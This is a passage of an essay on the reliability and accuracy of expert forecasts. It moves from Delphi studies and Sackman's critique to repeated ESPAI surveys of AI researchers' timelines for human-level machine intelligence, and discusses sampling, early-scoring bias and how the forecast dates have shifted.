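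Sackman's main objection was that Dalkey had used answers given after the feedback, when the panelists were no longer independent. An odd–even comparison also measures the wrong thing for Delphi. It shows whether someone who does well on half the questions also does well on the other half, which a psychologist needs to know before ranking pupils. A Delphi client instead wants to know whether a second panel would have given the same date.

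Dalkey also found that the medians became more reliable as the groups grew. Sackman dismissed this as unsurprising, because the standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of people. An organiser can still reduce the chance differences between panels by making them larger, and panels four times as large should roughly halve those differences.

### Two panels and 55 events

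In 1969 McLoughlin reported a comparison of two groups of experts who had independently forecast the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino thought this showed a "high degree of consistency". Sackman doubled 3.54 and concluded that the true median lay within about seven years of the forecast, which he thought was not very good for events expected within twenty years.

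He had used the wrong standard deviation. McLoughlin's figure describes the difference between two medians, and both of them contain error. If the panels err independently and each median has a standard deviation of σ, then

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

so σ is 3.54 divided by √2, or about 2.5 years. The band around one panel's median is therefore about five years either side, and around the average of the two panels about three and a half. Sackman's seven years is the right answer to a different question, namely how far a second panel's median is likely to be from the first's.

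A ten-year band is still wide for events less than twenty years away. A client told to expect an invention in 1980 would have to plan for any year from 1975 to 1985. Sackman's complaint therefore still applies after the correction, but less strongly.

The correction also assumes that the two panels make unrelated mistakes. If experts in both panels read the same journals and share the same hopes, they will make some of the same errors, and these disappear when one median is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the panels' errors, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The same 3.54 years then implies very different bands:

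| Correlation between the panels' errors | Standard deviation of one panel's median | Band around one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | ± 5 years |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | ± 7 years |
| 0.9 | 7.9 years | ± 16 years |

Sackman's figure is right if the correlation was 0.5. McLoughlin's comparison can't show what it was, because the correlation depends on when the events happened.

A standard deviation of differences also leaves out any constant gap between the panels. It would have been zero if one panel had dated every event ten years later than the other. The result covers only the nearer events, and Martino had found that forecasts in many Delphi studies were more spread out for events expected further in the future, so two panels would probably differ more on events in the twenty-first century.

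McLoughlin's panels show that Delphi could give fairly repeatable medians for near-term technology. Martino's other evidence was weaker. He listed pairs of similar items from different studies that had received similar dates, but as Sackman pointed out, he gave no correlation and did not mention the pairs that disagreed. Someone searching hundreds of studies would find some matches by chance. Sackman wanted organisers to repeat a whole study some years later with a new panel and the original procedure, and he reported that nobody had published one.

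### Early checks against events

Helmer reported in 1952 on a Delphi study of that year's presidential election. After four rounds, the seven panelists had converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. Sackman cited this as one sign that Delphi's results were untrustworthy. But a coin toss would have had an even chance of being wrong too, so one election is very weak evidence about the method's accuracy. It is better evidence that growing agreement among panelists does not mean their forecast is right.

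Delphi's defenders claimed that studies with checkable answers had shown it to be accurate. They relied on Dalkey's almanac questions and on some short-term predictions that Martino described. Sackman replied that knowing a city's population does not prepare someone to forecast a complex event decades ahead. He was right that Delphi's laboratory results do not establish its long-range accuracy, although they are a reason to expect that pooling answers helps somewhat.

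An accurate forecast may also not be worth the effort if a simpler method does nearly as well. Sackman cited a 1965 study in which Zarnowitz examined eight sets of expert forecasts of America's gross national product between 1953 and 1963. The experts missed by an average of $10 billion, or about 2 per cent. Adding the previous year's increase to the latest figure would have missed by $12 billion. Sackman called the two errors effectively the same. The experts' error was a sixth smaller, which might matter to a treasury, but they were accurate mostly because the economy usually grows by about as much as it did the year before. Long-range technological events rarely have a comparable baseline, so an organiser will find it harder to tell whether a panel has added anything.

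The 1977 review in *Should we trust the oracle?* came closer to testing long-range Delphi forecasting. Its contributors found that their 1969 forecasts had been too optimistic. They were judging their own work, a weakness Sackman called bootstrap validation, though their verdict was at least not self-serving. They also looked back after only eight years, and such an early review tends to make a panel seem too optimistic.

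### How an early score misleads

Suppose a panel expects five events in 2030, but they happen in 2025, 2026, 2030, 2034 and 2035. The average error is zero. Someone who checks at the end of 2026 can see only the first two events and will conclude that the panel's dates were on average four and a half years too late.

A scorer who starts from the forecasts can make the opposite mistake. Suppose two events will both happen in 2030, and the panel expected one in 2025 and the other in 2035. In 2026 the scorer checks only the forecasts that have come due, sees that the first event has not happened, and concludes that the panel was too optimistic. The second forecast was wrong by just as much in the other direction, but nobody can know that yet.

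The contributors in 1977 were in much the same position as the second scorer. They could see which developments expected by 1977 had failed to appear, but they could not yet tell whether an event expected in 1990 would be late. Their verdict may still have been correct, although after eight years it was easier to identify dates that were too early than dates that were too late.

To avoid both mistakes, the scorer has to include every item and compare the probability the panel gave it of happening by the scoring date with whether it happened. Events that have not happened then count as evidence too. If a panel gave each of ten events a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2026, about three should have happened. If eight have, the panel's dates were probably too late, and if none has, they were probably too early. The Brier score described earlier makes this comparison for each probability separately.

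Even this calculation can overstate the evidence if the events have a common cause. One advance in language models may let machines do a dozen tasks within a year, and a panel that failed to foresee it will be wrong about all twelve. Those errors should count as closer to one large mistake than to twelve independent ones.

### Four editions of one survey

ESPAI is the nearest thing in AI forecasting to the repeated study that Sackman wanted, since AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to new samples of researchers four times. It collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reported the main figures. The table shows the years at which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance:

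| Edition | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The FAOL date for the 2016 survey comes from adding that survey's 75-year gap to its HLMI date. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2059. According to Grace and colleagues, small code changes and better data cleaning later moved it to 2060, so the analysis alone can shift the date by a year.

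Researchers' forecast of the wait for HLMI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. It would have fallen by eight years if their views had stayed the same.

The HLMI dates forecast in the 2016 and 2022 surveys are only a year apart, even though different people answered, which suggests good reliability. But the FAOL date moved 28 years later between the two surveys, so either the survey was much less reliable on that question or opinion had changed about FAOL but not about HLMI.

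Part of the difference comes from the shape of the averaged curves. In 2023 the FAOL forecast took 65 years, from 2051 to 2116, to rise from 20 to 50 per cent, which is less than half a percentage point a year. If respondents had given probabilities five points higher on average, the 50 per cent date would have been more than a decade earlier. The HLMI forecast rose from 10 to 50 per cent in only 20 years, so the same five points would have moved its date by two or three years. The 48-year move in FAOL between 2022 and 2023 may therefore reflect a change in opinion no larger than the one behind the 13-year move in HLMI. The chance of each milestone by a fixed year would be a steadier measure for comparing editions than the 50 per cent date.

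Medians can jump for a similar reason. On the broadest version of the extinction question, the median answer doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5 until half the respondents give 10 or more, and a change of a few points was enough to double it. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who saw this version gave at least 10 per cent. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent did in 2024, across all three versions combined.

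### Why the date moved by thirteen years

The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which could be because the questionnaire is unreliable, the respondents were different, or researchers learned something.

Chance differences between samples are the least likely cause of the shift in forecasts. Grace and colleagues found significant changes in both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts (p = 0.005 for FAOL). But these tests compare two groups of respondents, so they cannot show whether the same people would have changed their answers.

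In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues, up from two in 2022, and almost four times as many people answered. Grace and colleagues write that adding venues did not appear to have a notable effect on opinion, and a rough upper limit on the effect of geography supports them. Respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates. Even if the 2022 sample had included none of them, which is unrealistic, adding them in 2023 would have brought the average forward by only about four years (39 per cent of 11 years).

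That leaves new information as the most plausible cause of most of the change. In the year before the 2023 survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, other companies released competing systems, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI's dangers. These events gave researchers good reason to revise their forecasts, but the excitement may also have influenced them, and a change of mood would move the dates in the same way.

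The narrower tasks help somewhat to tell these apart. For the 32 tasks in both editions, the 50 per cent date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. If respondents had simply become more excited about AI, nearly all the tasks would probably have moved earlier. The mixture suggests that they considered the tasks separately, though some of the movement must be noise, since each task had only around 250 estimates in 2023. Grace and colleagues give the average change a standard error of 0.18 years. The usual formula gives about 0.35, based on a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks, but an average change of a year is hard to attribute to chance with either figure.

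AI Impacts could separate the causes by surveying some people more than once. If it asked several hundred respondents the same questions twice, two weeks apart, when little had happened in AI, differences between their two sets of answers would measure the unreliability of the questionnaire. If it asked them again after a year, alongside a fresh sample, any further change in their answers would show how far researchers had changed their minds. A gap between the two groups would suggest differences in who was sampled, or an effect of having answered before.

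The Forecasting Research Institute has already done part of this by asking the LEAP panel twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-level scale. Of the rest, 15 per cent gave a higher answer and 11 per cent a lower one.

About a quarter of the participants therefore changed their answers substantially, in both directions, on a scale where one point separates credit cards from electricity. They had all lived through the same nine months of news, so much of this change probably came from people reconsidering a hard question, or from noise in their answers. The changes largely cancelled out in the average, which shows that a group forecast can be much more repeatable than the individual forecasts in it.

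Changes in the sample are harder to rule out for the fourth edition of ESPAI. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent the year before. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Almost a quarter of those who answered were outside the group it meant to survey. If AI Impacts did not filter earlier editions in the same way, the difference could account for some of the forecast's move from 2047 to 2042.

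The fourth edition probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The pool of eligible respondents has therefore changed since 2023, even though the selection rule has not. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than university researchers do, the 2042 date is too late as a summary of the field, and opinion has changed more than the series shows.

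### What has come due

Some of ESPAI's narrower forecasts already look too late. In 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own, build a payment-processing website from scratch, and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work. Coding agents can now download and fine-tune a language model, two years early. An even chance by 2028 allows for arrival in 2026, so this result alone does not show that the forecasts were wrong, but early arrival of most tasks with similar dates would.

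Early scoring biases both examples, because tasks that machines have mastered are easy to notice. The 2023 respondents put six of the 39 tasks more than ten years away. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to install the wiring in a new house in 17. A proof accepted in 2026 would immediately show that the first forecast was 19 years too late, but if the wiring forecast is too early, nobody will know until after 2040.

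AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016 in the later editions, whether or not its own researchers thought AI had already achieved it. Respondents who believed a task was already feasible had to answer in a format designed for future dates. If many others still expected it to take several years, respondents disagreed about the present as well as the future. Sackman similarly observed that Delphi panelists often disagreed about what existed "today".

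LEAP's question about the longest software task that AI will complete by the end of 2026 is one-sided in another way, because a record can only rise. The record set in May showed that the public's median was too low, but until 31 December nobody can show that the experts' median is too high.

Some forecasts have been too early and others too late. The 1964 IQ-test forecast was too early, and so were the 1969 forecasts, by the panelists' own account. Sackman would have expected this from people promoting their own fields, and Nanus, Wooten and Borko admitted that their panel on multinational computer systems probably had some bias of this kind. More recent AI forecasts have tended to be too late, at least on tasks that language models can do. A planner therefore can't correct a new forecast simply by adding or subtracting a few years.

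The HLMI dates cannot be scored until machines reach the milestone, but they have moved steadily earlier, which is a reason to doubt them. Someone who expects to give HLMI a higher probability next year, whatever happens in the meantime, should give it that probability now. If each new survey keeps moving the date earlier, researchers are probably reacting too slowly to what they see. Three moves, of one, thirteen and five years, are too few to establish this, and the developments that surprised researchers in 2023 may have been hard to foresee.

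For the next real test of accuracy, AI Impacts can now score the ten-year probabilities that ESPAI's fixed-years group gave in 2016, since the ten years ended in 2026. Scoring every task, including those that machines still cannot do, would avoid counting only the successes. Independent judges would have to decide which tasks are feasible, using the definitions that respondents saw. For respondents who gave dates instead of probabilities, AI Impacts could estimate the probability by 2026 from their fitted curves, then compare the accuracy of the two formats on the same tasks.
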